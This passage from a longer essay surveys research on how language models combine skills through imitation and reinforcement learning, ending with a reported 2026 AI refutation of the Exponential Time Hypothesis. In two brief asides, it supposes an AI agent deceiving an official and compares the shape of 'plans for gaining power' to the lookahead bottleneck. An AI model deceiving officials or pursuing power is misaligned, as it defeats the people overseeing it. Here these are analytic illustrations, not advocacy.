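Some evidence suggests that language models have a lot to gain in this way. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) applied a related method to whole answers from a model without further training, favouring those the model rated as most probable overall. On reasoning problems, the model's single attempts were about as good as those of a model that had also been trained with reinforcement learning. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) recovered most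 of the gain with a simpler procedure, which writes several answers in parallel and keeps extending whichever ones the model rates as most probable. The good answers were already among those the model rated as probable, but ordinary sampling often missed them.

### When the crowd is wrong

In the example with the queen, suppose four of the five players shared the same favourite mistake. The network would give that mistake a probability of 48% and the right move 40%, so at a temperature close to 0 it would make the mistake every time.

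Real players do share mistakes. Maia is a family of networks that learned from Lichess players at different levels, and the version that learned from players rated 1100 to 1199 plays at around 1500. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare it to a committee whose members' individual mistakes average out. But it still makes many human blunders. When a person makes a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can simply take it, Maia predicts that exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. CSSLab (2020), the research group behind Maia, had thought it possible that weak players simply play good moves with random blunders mixed in. Random blunders would be unpredictable, so Maia's success shows that players at the same level share some weaknesses, which a vote among them cannot remove.

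Language models have the same trouble with popular wrong answers. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically sampled 1,500 answers per question at each of at least 16 temperatures. On nearly all the questions, the model was either always right at a temperature of zero and got worse as the temperature rose, or always wrong at zero and needed some randomness to have any chance of being right.

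Zhang and colleagues suspect that the network with the 1500 cap failed to beat the players it learned from because their moves lacked variety. In common positions, players' choices varied less as the cap rose, so a vote among them would have fewer individual errors to remove. The evidence is thin. It comes from three sets of games and leaves out most of the middle of each game, where positions rarely repeat. All three networks also ended up with ratings near 1500, which may be about as well as such a small network could play without seeing the board.

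### Choosing the right expert

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the removal of errors *skill denoising* and describes two other ways an imitator can outperform its sources. One is *skill selection*, in which the imitator learns from people who are good at different things and follows whoever knows the subject at hand.

Selection can work even at a temperature of 1 if people write mostly about what they know, because it drops the assumption that every source is equally likely to contribute in every situation. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 50% of cryptography questions correctly, while a cryptographer has the opposite scores. On an even mixture of questions, each gets 70%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, an imitator gets 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% on both subjects. If each wrote equally about both subjects, the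 imitator would get 70%.

To test these ideas, Abreu and colleagues created a fictional world with about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts. They trained a language model on text written by simulated experts, who each knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about others.

In the denoising test, each expert was right about 20% of the facts and the errors were random. A model that learned from 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but about 20% at a temperature of 1. In the selection test, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts. The model could become almost perfectly accurate if there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about their own areas.

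A language model learns from the writing of lawyers, programmers, salespeople and many others. Selection could therefore give it more named steps than any one person knows, even though someone already knows each step.

### Combining facts from different people

*Skill generalization*, the last of the three, covers questions that no single source could answer. Suppose one expert in the fictional world knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. Neither knows who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. Someone who had read both could work out where Glimmerhold died and then who governs that place, composing facts in the same way that one can compose actions.

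Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert one cluster. They trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. They also included as many as 80,000 sentences that joined two facts from the same cluster, which taught the model what a two-step answer looks like. Then they asked it questions that required facts from two different clusters.

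| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Training with all 80,000 joined examples | 34% |
| The same, with more varied wording | 37% |
| Writing down the intermediate fact before answering | Over 60% |

The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly, so most of its errors came from failing to join them. Its accuracy rose steadily with the number of joined examples, and a wider range of these examples helped more than varied wording. Rewording the paragraphs of single facts, in styles from plain templates to flowery encyclopedia entries, helped a little, and rewording the joined sentences had no effect.

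Abreu and colleagues offer an explanation based on simplicity. A model could memorise each two-step answer separately, or it could store the single facts and learn a general rule for looking up two in a row. Once the joined examples outnumber the single facts by more than a fixed margin, set by how hard the rule is to learn, storing the facts and the rule takes less space than storing every answer. A learner biased towards simple solutions would then adopt the rule and could apply it to new pairs. In the experiment, the 80,000 joined examples outnumbered the 54,500 facts, yet the model answered only about a third of the new questions correctly. Unless the margin is very large, real training follows this argument only loosely.

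Writing down the intermediate fact helped because it split one hard question into two easy ones, each of which some expert could have answered. Agents that plan in sentences can split problems the same way. However, the questions in this experiment already specified which two relations to follow, while a planner has to work out which steps are worth combining.

### Looking ahead

An imitator learns how often people make a move, which is only an indirect sign of whether the move is good. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that imitation works less well for stronger players. The Maia network that imitates players rated 1900 to 1999 plays hundreds of points below them. Jacob and colleagues suggest that this is because strong players plan further ahead. In support of this, adding a tree search to Maia improved its predictions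 of human moves by 0.2 percentage points for the weakest group of players and 1.1 points for the strongest.

Chess networks that don't look ahead have reached grandmaster strength by copying strong chess programs, according to *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which describes an unrelated system despite its name. The limit on how well a model trained only on human games can play therefore seems to come at least partly from those games.

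Search can raise that ceiling without any new examples. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a network called Allie on 91 million human games to predict both the next move and the winner. Against opponents rated 2500, Allie performed at 2260 when it always played the move it predicted as most likely. It performed at 2528 when it explored about 50 continuations per move and compared them using its own predictions of the winner. The network had learned only from human games, but search let it choose a move because of where it led, even if people seldom played it.

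Imitation alone can thus make human strategies more reliable, combine the skills of many people and connect some facts that nobody had connected before. But it gives a system no way to discover that an unpopular step is better than people think, or to recognise the value of a step that is absent from its data. Abreu and colleagues leave this "skill discovery" outside their framework. AlphaGo achieved it in Go by playing out the consequences of unusual moves, and a system that learned only from human records would also need some way to test its ideas.

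## Training language models to combine skills they already have

Reinforcement learning rewards a language model based on whether its answer works, so in principle a model could use it to learn which sequences of known steps produce a working answer. Ordinary problems are a poor test of this, because a model that solves one may have read the solution during training. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore gave a set of steps meaningless names, taught a model each step separately, and then checked whether it could combine them.

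### Twenty-five functions

Each step is one of 25 functions that turn one string of characters into another. One removes the vowels, another doubles every character, and a third alternates the letters between lower and upper case. The model gets only labels such as "func_16", which don't indicate what a function does.

In the first stage of training, Yuan and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, the code of one function at a time and asked it to work out what the function did to a short string. They kept the correct answers, deleted the code from the questions, and trained the model to give the same answers without it. The model had to memorise what each function's label meant, because it never saw the code again.

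The second stage can compose the functions by nesting one inside another. One of the test problems was func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))). The innermost function comes first:

1. func_2 removes the vowels, which turns "htoek" into "htk".
2. func_14 doubles every character, which gives "hhttkk".
3. func_10 alternates the case, starting with lower case, which gives "hHtTkK".

The order matters, because alternating the case before doubling would give "hhTTkk". A model with only supervised training answered "hToEk", which is the result of applying func_10 to the original string. A model that had practised single functions with reinforcement learning answered "hTk", leaving out the doubling. A third model, which had practised pairs of functions, got the right answer after long, repetitive working.

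### Practising one function or two

During reinforcement learning, Yuan and colleagues rewarded the model when its final string was correct and never showed it how to work through a nested problem. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and training made the correct ones more likely. The researchers dropped any problem where the answers were all right or all wrong, because the model could learn nothing from it.

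The model learned all 25 functions in the first stage. The second stage trained it on only some of them, and the tests used the others, so it could not pass by memorizing pairs.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
| Supervised training on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

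Training on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90% but did little for nested ones. Training on pairs also improved accuracy on longer sequences that the model had not been trained on, from 1% to about 15% for sequences of four functions.

In the supervised comparison, the researchers had the model answer the same pair problems, trained it on its own correct answers, and repeated the process. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a similar gap for an even smaller model. After thorough training on single skills, reinforcement learning on combinations brought that model to 37% on questions unlike those in its training, compared with 10% for supervised training on combinations.

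The model's skill at joining functions carried over only partly to longer sequences. If it had the same chance of error at each function, 64% accuracy on pairs would imply 80% per function, and so 51% on three functions and 41% on four. Its actual accuracy was about half that or less. One possible reason is that functions such as doubling lengthen the string, which makes the next function harder to apply.

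The model's errors also changed after it practised pairs. Before, it ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers to three-function problems and misread it in more than a third. Afterwards it never ignored the nesting. It answered 28% of the problems correctly, and in another 55% it followed the right sequence but made a mistake inside one of the functions.

Yuan and colleagues then tried the models on Countdown, a number game in which the player must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 99 from 95, 14 and 18 with 95 − 14 + 18. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown, and had practised only single string functions with reinforcement learning, solved about 20% of puzzles with three numbers. One that had also practised pairs of string functions solved 35%, although it had never been trained on Countdown with reinforcement learning. With four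 numbers, the second model solved only about 6% and the others almost none. A model that had practised the string pairs without learning the basics of Countdown failed completely.

The Countdown result is more informative about planning than the string results because the model has to find a sequence of steps in Countdown. In the string problems, the functions and their order are given, so the model only has to carry them out.

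### More likely, or new?

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning adds any skills to a language model. They think the model can already produce the solutions, though rarely, and that training only makes them more likely. In an earlier blog version of their paper, Yuan and colleagues contrast language models with AlphaZero, which learned Go from scratch. A language model is trained on so much text before reinforcement learning that it is hard to tell a new skill from an old one it seldom used.

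The main evidence for the doubters' view uses a measure called *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 1% to 60% per attempt. With 100 attempts, the untrained model succeeds 63% of the time and the trained one almost always. With 1,000, both almost always succeed. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the gap narrowed in this way on standard reasoning problems, and they and others concluded that training had made existing solutions more reliable without adding new ones.

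Yuan and colleagues reply that the gap narrows as attempts increase on problems the model could already solve, where it had little reason to learn anything. Their own results show the same narrowing for one and two functions, but the gap widens for longer sequences. With five functions, the model that had practised pairs led by 4 percentage points when each model had one attempt and by about 25 points when each had 1,024. They attribute the doubters' conclusion, which they call a "reranking illusion", to averaging over easy and hard problems.

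The reply shows that reinforcement learning can bring solutions within practical reach. But if the gap between the trained and untrained models widens with more attempts, that doesn't prove the untrained model lacked those solutions. Suppose training raises the chance of success per attempt from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. With one attempt, the gap is about a tenth of a percentage point. With 1,000 attempts, the untrained model succeeds 1% of the time and the trained one 63%, even though training only multiplied a small probability by a hundred. Yuan and colleagues themselves note that any reasonable model would eventually succeed with unlimited attempts.

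Whether training gives an agent a new strategy or makes an existing one much more likely often matters less than how many attempts the agent gets. If it can practise a thousand times on a copy of a computer system, a 1% chance of success per attempt is nearly as good as certainty. If it has only one attempt at deceiving an official, training that raises its chance of success from 1% to 60% matters a great deal, even if the agent could already have produced the plan.

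*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) gives the doubters' view clear support. Its experiments controlled which methods a model learned before reinforcement learning. Each problem applies a series of additions and multiplications to a number, using a disguised arithmetic with only eleven numbers. The model must find the result from the starting number in some problems, and the starting number from the result in others. A solver can work forwards through the operations or backwards from the end, undoing each one. Either method can solve both kinds of problem, but working forwards suits finding the result and working backwards suits finding the starting number.

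The researchers taught small models one of two methods or a random mixture of both, using problems with two to five operations. They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine operations.

| Methods taught beforehand | Correct before reinforcement learning | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 25% | 51% |
| Forwards only | 57% | 58% |
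| Both | 47% | 96% |

The model that could use both methods soon learned which to use for each problem. The model that could use only the forward method stayed at about 11% on problems that asked for the starting number. It never learned to work backwards, although doing so would have raised its reward considerably. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved the models' use of the methods they already had, but they saw no new methods emerge.

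### Chains and branches

Yuan and colleagues' most robust finding is perhaps that practice on single functions hardly helps with nested ones. A model can know every step of a plan and still be unable to combine them. *OMEGA*, by Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), had already found this in mathematics. The researchers trained a model on two kinds of problem separately, then tested it on problems that needed both skills. For example, the model practised finding the highest common factor of two whole numbers and factorising polynomials. It then had to find the highest common factor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factorise as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. The model improved on the separate skills, but in almost all cases the improvement did not carry over to problems that combined them.

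*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the same point more broadly, using lists, trees and other structures in which programs store data. In a single-step problem, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 in the list [1, 2, 3]. Positions count from zero, so the answer is [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a combined problem, the model might have to make that insertion, then delete the item at position 0, which leaves [2, 4, 3], and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. One copy of the model practised single-step problems and another practised combined problems, for the same number of training steps.

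The combined problems came in three forms. A *single-skill chain* repeats one operation, such as insertion. A *multi-skill chain* switches between operations, as in the example. A *branching graph* has steps that need results from more than one earlier step. For example, a model could add eight numbers in pairs, then add the four totals in pairs, and then add the last two. Each later sum needs two earlier results, and the model may have just written down only the second.

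In all three forms, the model that practised combined problems also did well on single steps, while the model that practised only single steps gained little on combined problems. The difference was largest for branching graphs. Both models could do the single steps almost perfectly, but the single-step model's performance fell to nearly zero on larger graphs. The model that practised combined problems did much better, though its performance also declined steeply as the graphs grew.

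He and colleagues explain the asymmetry by setting a limit on the chance of failing a combined problem:

chance of failure ≤ C × error rate on single steps

*C* is larger when single-step practice covers the situations that arise in the middle of a chain less well. It is never smaller than the number of steps. With 20 steps and a 1% error rate, the chance of failure is at most 20% if practice covered those situations in the right proportions. If one situation is five times as common in the chains as it was in practice, *C* rises to 100 and the limit to 100%, so 99% accuracy on single steps doesn't guarantee any success on chains. Some situations never occur in single-step practice, such as two steps being ready at the same time in a branching graph. Conversely, if an early mistake ruins the result, a model that completes chains must be getting their first steps right.

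He and colleagues also ran a small trial on requests that require a model to call software tools, which is closer to what agents do. Training on requests that needed one call transferred poorly to requests that needed several, but the reverse transferred well.

### Which combinations models learn first

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) criticise earlier work, including that of Yuan and colleagues, for combining steps only in chains, where one function is applied after another. They argue that making a familiar kind of chain longer does not give it a new structure. They trained models on Countdown puzzles with three and four numbers.

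To test for new structures, the researchers removed every training puzzle built on the pattern A ÷ B + C, such as 8 ÷ 2 + 5 = 9, along with all its four-number extensions. The model learned to use these patterns anyway. Before training, it could already write them, but it very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. It mostly learned when to use a form of expression it already had, and Move 37 surprised its commentators for a similar reason.

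Structure also determined which puzzles were hard. The models first learned balanced expressions, which split the work into two equal halves, such as (8 − 2) × (3 + 1) = 24. The hardest expressions had a simple left side and a complicated right side. For example, 1, 3, 4 and 6 make 24 as 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4), because the bracket equals a quarter and 6 divided by a quarter is 24. A model writing from left to right has to write "6 ÷" before it has written the bracket that makes this a good first step. Park and colleagues call this the "lookahead bottleneck".

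The smallest model's four-number expressions with a division at the top level were right 88% of the time when balanced, 77% when the complicated part came first and 61% when it came last. With a model about five times the size, the gap between the last two was smaller, at 83% and 80%. The order of learning was different in a supervised comparison, which suggests that the bottleneck comes from reinforcement learning rather than the game.

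Park and colleagues found a similar tendency in a program that writes mathematical proofs. The harder part came last in about 35% of the relevant proofs in its supervised training data, compared with 29% of the proofs it wrote for the same problems after reinforcement learning. This is weaker evidence because the researchers could not examine the program just before reinforcement learning.

Many plans for gaining power would have the difficult shape. For example, giving up a visible advantage early is worthwhile only if an elaborate later stage makes up for the loss. If the bottleneck also affects planning, models will find such plans later than plans made of two manageable halves, although the gap was narrower in the larger model, which suggests that size helps.

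### Why some models never start

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested combinations, and their result seems to contradict the string experiment. They linked several of their arithmetic problems so that each answer was needed to solve the next. In ordinary numbers, a two-part problem might ask what number multiplied by 5 gives 5, and then what number added to that answer gives 1. The answers are 1 and 0.

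One model's supervised training included two-part problems, and another's included only single problems. Both were then trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. The first improved substantially, but the second didn't improve at all, although it had the skills for each part. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can extend a model's ability to combine skills but doesn't create it from scratch, which they say is in tension with the work of Yuan and colleagues.

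Much of the tension may come from how often each model succeeded at the start. Reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen until an attempt earns a reward, so early learning depends on the untrained model's pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. Yuan and colleagues allowed 16 attempts per problem and began with pairs. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of 16 succeeds 81% of the time, so the model can learn from most problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues allowed eight attempts and began with chains of three to five parts. If a model solves such chains once in a thousand attempts, it will succeed on fewer than 1% of the problems.

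*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation with its own string functions. On sequences of four functions, reinforcement learning alone never reached 3% accuracy. Supervised examples of combinations raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half as much training as in the failed attempt. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which reuses the functions from Yuan and colleagues, likewise finds that reinforcement learning and worked examples of combinations support each other.

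In these studies, then, practice on separate skills was seldom enough, and reinforcement learning improved combinations once a model sometimes got them right. The studies don't show where the first successes come from. Llama had already been trained on a lot of computer code, where nested functions are common, before Yuan and colleagues began, so their training may have revived an ability it already had. The model that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used had presumably been trained on code too, yet it never began to succeed at chaining skills. It was about a fifth of the size and faced a different task with longer chains, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

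To remove uncertainty about the model's earlier training data, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) used an artificial setting in which they knew all of that data. Their title, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, indicates that they agree with Yuan and colleagues.

It is also unclear how much supervised training helps. It failed to teach pairs in the string experiment but gave models a useful start in *Select and Improve* and *Compositional Self-Improvement*. The training examples may partly explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues used only the model's own correct answers, which were probably few and poorly reasoned at first, whereas the two-part problems in *Select and Improve* came with systematic worked solutions.

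### What a harness adds

A harness is the program that turns a language model into an agent, and it controls what the model sees at each call. If models struggle to keep track of long sequences, a harness could do some of the tracking for them. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies a harness that keeps a long input in a separate file. The model writes code to cut the input into pieces and sends each piece to a fresh copy of itself. Each copy then gets a short, familiar problem, even if the whole task is new.

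In this harness, a model that practised on short tasks could often do much longer ones. In one case, the practice texts had at most 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the test texts had up to 4 million. Some methods also carried over to new subjects. For example, a model that had practised finding texts written in a similar style got better at finding similar mathematics problems.

The benefit was smaller on eight harder sets of tasks that were structured differently from the practice tasks. The same kind of practice raised a weaker model's average score on them from 15 to 22 and a stronger one's from 46 to 49. The weaker model also learned to call its copies less often. Zhang and colleagues made more progress by having Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model, work out how to divide up each type of task and write practice problems to match. Supervised training on solutions that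 followed Opus's hints raised the stronger model's average to 59. The harness let the models divide the work, but much of the knowledge of how to divide it came from Opus.

Their last experiment directly measured how well this newly trained model combined skills. They chose 87 tasks that it solved 97.5% of the time and put them in random groups of four, where the model had to solve each task to unlock the next. If the tasks had not affected one another, it would have completed about 90% of the groups, but it completed 55%.

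Zhang and colleagues then gave the model a hint to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy of the whole harness, which would do the same. The hint lowered the success rate to 47%, but training on examples of passing work along raised it to 78%. Training on the same examples didn't help the original model, which solved the individual tasks only 58% of the time. It completed 19% of the groups without this training and 10% with it. As in Yuan and colleagues' Countdown test, the model needed both the separate skills and practice in combining them.

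Passing the remaining work to a fresh copy of itself is something an AI can do and a person can't. People can only delegate to somebody who has different skills and may need time to learn the job. Here the copy already knew everything the original had learned, and it started without the clutter of the earlier tasks.

### Problems that need another method

Combining skills can't help a model that lacks one of the skills it needs. When He and colleagues trained a model on combined problems, it improved only modestly on tasks that also required unfamiliar skills, such as turning a story about clinic appointments into a formal data structure.

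Sun and colleagues tested this more severely in *OMEGA*. They trained a model on problems that yield to a standard method and then gave it similar-looking problems on which that method fails. For example, the model learned to solve polynomial equations by listing the fractions that could be solutions and trying each in turn. The test included

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

The only candidates are 1, 2 and 4 and their negatives, and none works. But writing *x* as t − 2/t cancels most of the terms and leaves t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4. This is a quadratic in t⁵, and one solution is t⁵ = 8, which gives *x* ≈ 0.196.

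Reinforcement learning made the model better at using the standard methods, but its accuracy stayed near zero on most of the problems that needed a different method. Before training, the model did unusually well on the harder version of one type of problem, finding the rank of a matrix, and training made it do worse. Rewarding a method that works on the practice problems can apparently lead a model to keep using it on problems where it doesn't work.

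This is a limit on what that training achieved, but it is weak evidence about the leading models of 2026, because Sun and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about a thousand problems at a time. The substitution that solves the equation above is also a known technique, so a model trained on more mathematics could recall it without inventing anything. Testing whether an AI can supply a missing step would require a problem that no published method solves.

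## The 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a problem of this kind. The computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, takes exponentially long to solve. Hundreds of later papers relied on the hypothesis, but nobody had proved or refuted it. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, a refutation by one of its internal models. A few hours later Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, by an internal Claude model. Both companies also supplied proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Daniel Lokshtanov, a professor in Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

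### What the hypothesis ruled out

The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is about on/off switches. Each rule mentions at most three of them, as in "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 3 is on", and the question is whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, use an example with three switches and two rules:

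- switch 1 or switch 2 is on;
- switch 2 or switch 3 is on.

Five of the eight settings satisfy both rules. Four of them have switch 2 on, and the fifth has switch 2 off and the other two on.

With *n* switches there are 2ⁿ settings, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 switches. Better algorithms avoid trying them all and take about 2^(cn) steps, where *c* is less than 1. If *c* is one third, the work doubles with every three extra switches instead of every one. The hypothesis, as stated in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), was that for some fixed *c* above zero, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps, even if that number is multiplied by a power of the formula's length.

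An algorithm that runs in 2^o(n) time beats every such *c* once the formula is large enough, because its exponent is a shrinking fraction of *n*. When the number of rules is at most a fixed multiple of the number of switches, the exponent in OpenAI's bound is a constant times n/√(log n). If the constant were 1 and the logarithm base 2, the exponent would be n/10 for a formula with 2¹⁰⁰ switches and n/100 for one with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. For formulas with any number of rules, the exponent has an extra factor of log log n, which grows extremely slowly. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) gives the same two bounds for Anthropic's algorithm.

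Both algorithms count the settings that obey every rule. Counting them is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist, so the models proved more than was needed to refute the hypothesis.

### OpenAI's dial

Counting a puzzle's good settings is much easier when the puzzle splits into separate parts. If 100 switches formed two groups of 50, and no rule involved switches from both, a computer could count the good settings of each group and multiply the two numbers. It would try 2 × 2⁵⁰ settings instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard puzzles don't split, because their rules connect all the switches. OpenAI's algorithm counts good settings in related puzzles that nearly split, then works back to the count for the original.

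It starts by scoring each rule 1 if a setting obeys it and 0 if not. The product of a setting's scores is 1 if it obeys every rule and 0 otherwise, so adding up these products over all settings gives the number of settings that obey every rule.

The algorithm then changes what some rules read, using a number *T* that Dias and Lima compare to a dial. In their example, the second rule now reads a blend, (1 − *T*) × switch 2 + *T* × switch 3, in place of switch 2, where "on" is 1 and "off" is 0. At *T* = 0 this is the original puzzle. At *T* = 1 the second rule reads only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into one part with switches 1 and 2, which has three good settings, and another with switch 3, which has one. The total is 3 × 1 = 3.

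For other values of *T*, the total is 5 − 2*T*, a straight line. Someone who knew only that the total is 3 at *T* = 1 and falls by 2 for each unit of *T* could therefore work back to *T* = 0 and get the right answer, 5, without counting in the original puzzle.

Larger puzzles give a curve instead of a line, so the algorithm needs several dial positions and, at each one, several rates of change. It also cannot cut every link between teams. Where a rule still depends on another team, the algorithm uses summaries of that team, such as how many of its switches are on, and the computer tries every combination of values the summaries could have. Smaller teams require more summaries, and fewer dial positions require more rates of change. Dias and Lima regard the construction that keeps all of these quantities small at once as the main technical part of the proof.

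### Anthropic's grid

An appendix to OpenAI's paper also proves a slightly better bound with tensor networks, which are sets of linked tables of numbers. Anthropic's algorithm uses them too. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, describes that algorithm's central problem. A network has many nodes, and each pair of nodes shares a string of λ bits. Every node has a table with a number for each combination of the strings it shares. For every possible choice of strings, the computer has to multiply the matching entries from all the tables, and then add up the products.

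A computer can simplify such a network by merging several nodes into one, since it can deal with the strings between them separately. The algorithm merges nodes as follows:

1. It arranges the nodes in a square grid, so that it can merge either each row or each column. Most pairs of nodes share neither a row nor a column, so their strings survive both kinds of merge.
2. It takes the two diagonals of each rectangle in the grid. Together they carry 2λ bits, which remain whether the rows or the columns merge. The algorithm rewrites this crossing as a sum of pieces, some of them negative. Each piece needs at most about 2.8λ bits when the costs of the two merges are added together, instead of 4λ.
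3. For each choice of pieces, it merges in whichever direction leaves fewer bits. On average that is at most about 1.4λ per crossing, instead of 2λ.
4. It groups the merged nodes into a smaller network of the original kind and repeats the process.

Rewriting the crossings creates many terms, but the number of pieces per crossing grows only as a power of λ, while the saving in each term grows exponentially with λ. When the strings are long, the saving outweighs the added terms.

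Each extra level of this process roughly squares the number of nodes the algorithm can handle, which doubles the logarithm. It also multiplies the exponent, as a share of the total number of bits, by about 0.71. Two levels therefore quadruple the logarithm and halve the exponent's share, which is why the final bound contains the square root of log *n*.

### Old techniques and new ideas

Most of the techniques had names before October 2026. Sparsification, which both algorithms use for formulas with many rules, comes from work by Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane on the hypothesis.

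| Ingredient | Algorithm | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsification: replacing a formula with many formulas that have fewer rules | Both | Named technique |
| Tensor network contraction: adding up products of linked tables | Both | Named technique |
| Hermite interpolation: finding a curve from its values and rates of change | OpenAI | Named technique |
| Parity checks from error-correcting codes | OpenAI | Named technique |
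| Eight-square identity: the product of two sums of eight squares is another such sum | Anthropic | Named technique |
| A dial that makes a puzzle split at chosen positions | OpenAI | New arrangement |
| A signed sum whose terms merge in different directions | Anthropic | Probably a new step |

The dial is hard to classify because only part of it was new. Dias and Lima describe OpenAI's method as combining a gradual change to the rules with interpolation, codes and sparsification, and they trace counting with polynomial identities to earlier work by Leslie Valiant. Recovering a hard quantity from a curve was therefore familiar. The new part was designing a curve whose easy points are the places where a tangled formula nearly splits.

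Anthropic's signed sum is a stronger candidate for a new step. Majdoddin had to coin a name for it, "Signed Network Sums", and then tested whether it was equivalent to an established method. For three tables, it was no better than existing methods. For four tables, it needs only about N^3.93 operations, where *N* is the number of possible strings on one link, while every method in the two established families needs at least N⁴.

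Complexity theorists normally talk about whole methods, and this one had no name, although it can be described as a combination of smaller known operations, such as expanding a product, merging tables and repeating. The method is better evidence of a new step than move 37 was, because Go players already had the words for that move.

### How much people contributed

Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. OpenAI dates its model's refutation to the same day. Tamindir attributes the claim that no human input was involved only to Anthropic, and it covers the search for the algorithm, not the choice of problem. People had posed the question and spent decades developing most of the techniques.

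Three scientists also spent ten days making OpenAI's proof more readable before publication, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Geekweek also quotes Impagliazzo, who was shocked that everything had happened on the same day. The coincidence suggests that the strongest models, which had presumably learned from much the same literature, had become able to refute the hypothesis, and it makes a single lucky run a poor explanation.

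It is less clear whether the refutation was also within people's reach. After an earlier OpenAI result disproved a different conjecture, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood argued that believing the conjecture had held people back. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, she says that the experts who explained the model's answer would have found one themselves if they had spent the same time looking for a counterexample. The tools for that result already existed. Daniel Litt, another mathematician, thought the model had been lucky to find a case where experts had missed something.

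Belief in the Exponential Time Hypothesis does less to explain why it wasn't refuted sooner. Ryan Williams of MIT, a leading researcher in the field, had publicly doubted it for years and told AFP that he felt vindicated. He had reason to look for a fast algorithm, but neither he nor anyone else had found one.

### Following the proof

After the models found the algorithms, people could work with them. Majdoddin's analysis of Anthropic's algorithm is dated 30 October, four days after the announcement, and cites separate calculations by two other researchers. Dias and Lima reduced the central idea of one algorithm to an example a reader can check by hand. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extended the results from logic puzzles to a general model of computers that can guess.

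Other theorists looked for a replacement hypothesis. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) showed that much of the earlier reasoning about hard problems still holds, with weaker conclusions, under an older hypothesis from 1990. That hypothesis rules out much faster algorithms, such as one that takes 2^√n steps, and the new algorithms are far slower than that. Majdoddin proved that a broad class of methods resembling Anthropic's can never reach that speed.

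This work is only partly evidence of what humans can understand unaided, because Majdoddin wrote his paper with two Claude models. They searched the literature, developed proofs and drafted text under his direction. He chose the questions and took responsibility for every statement.

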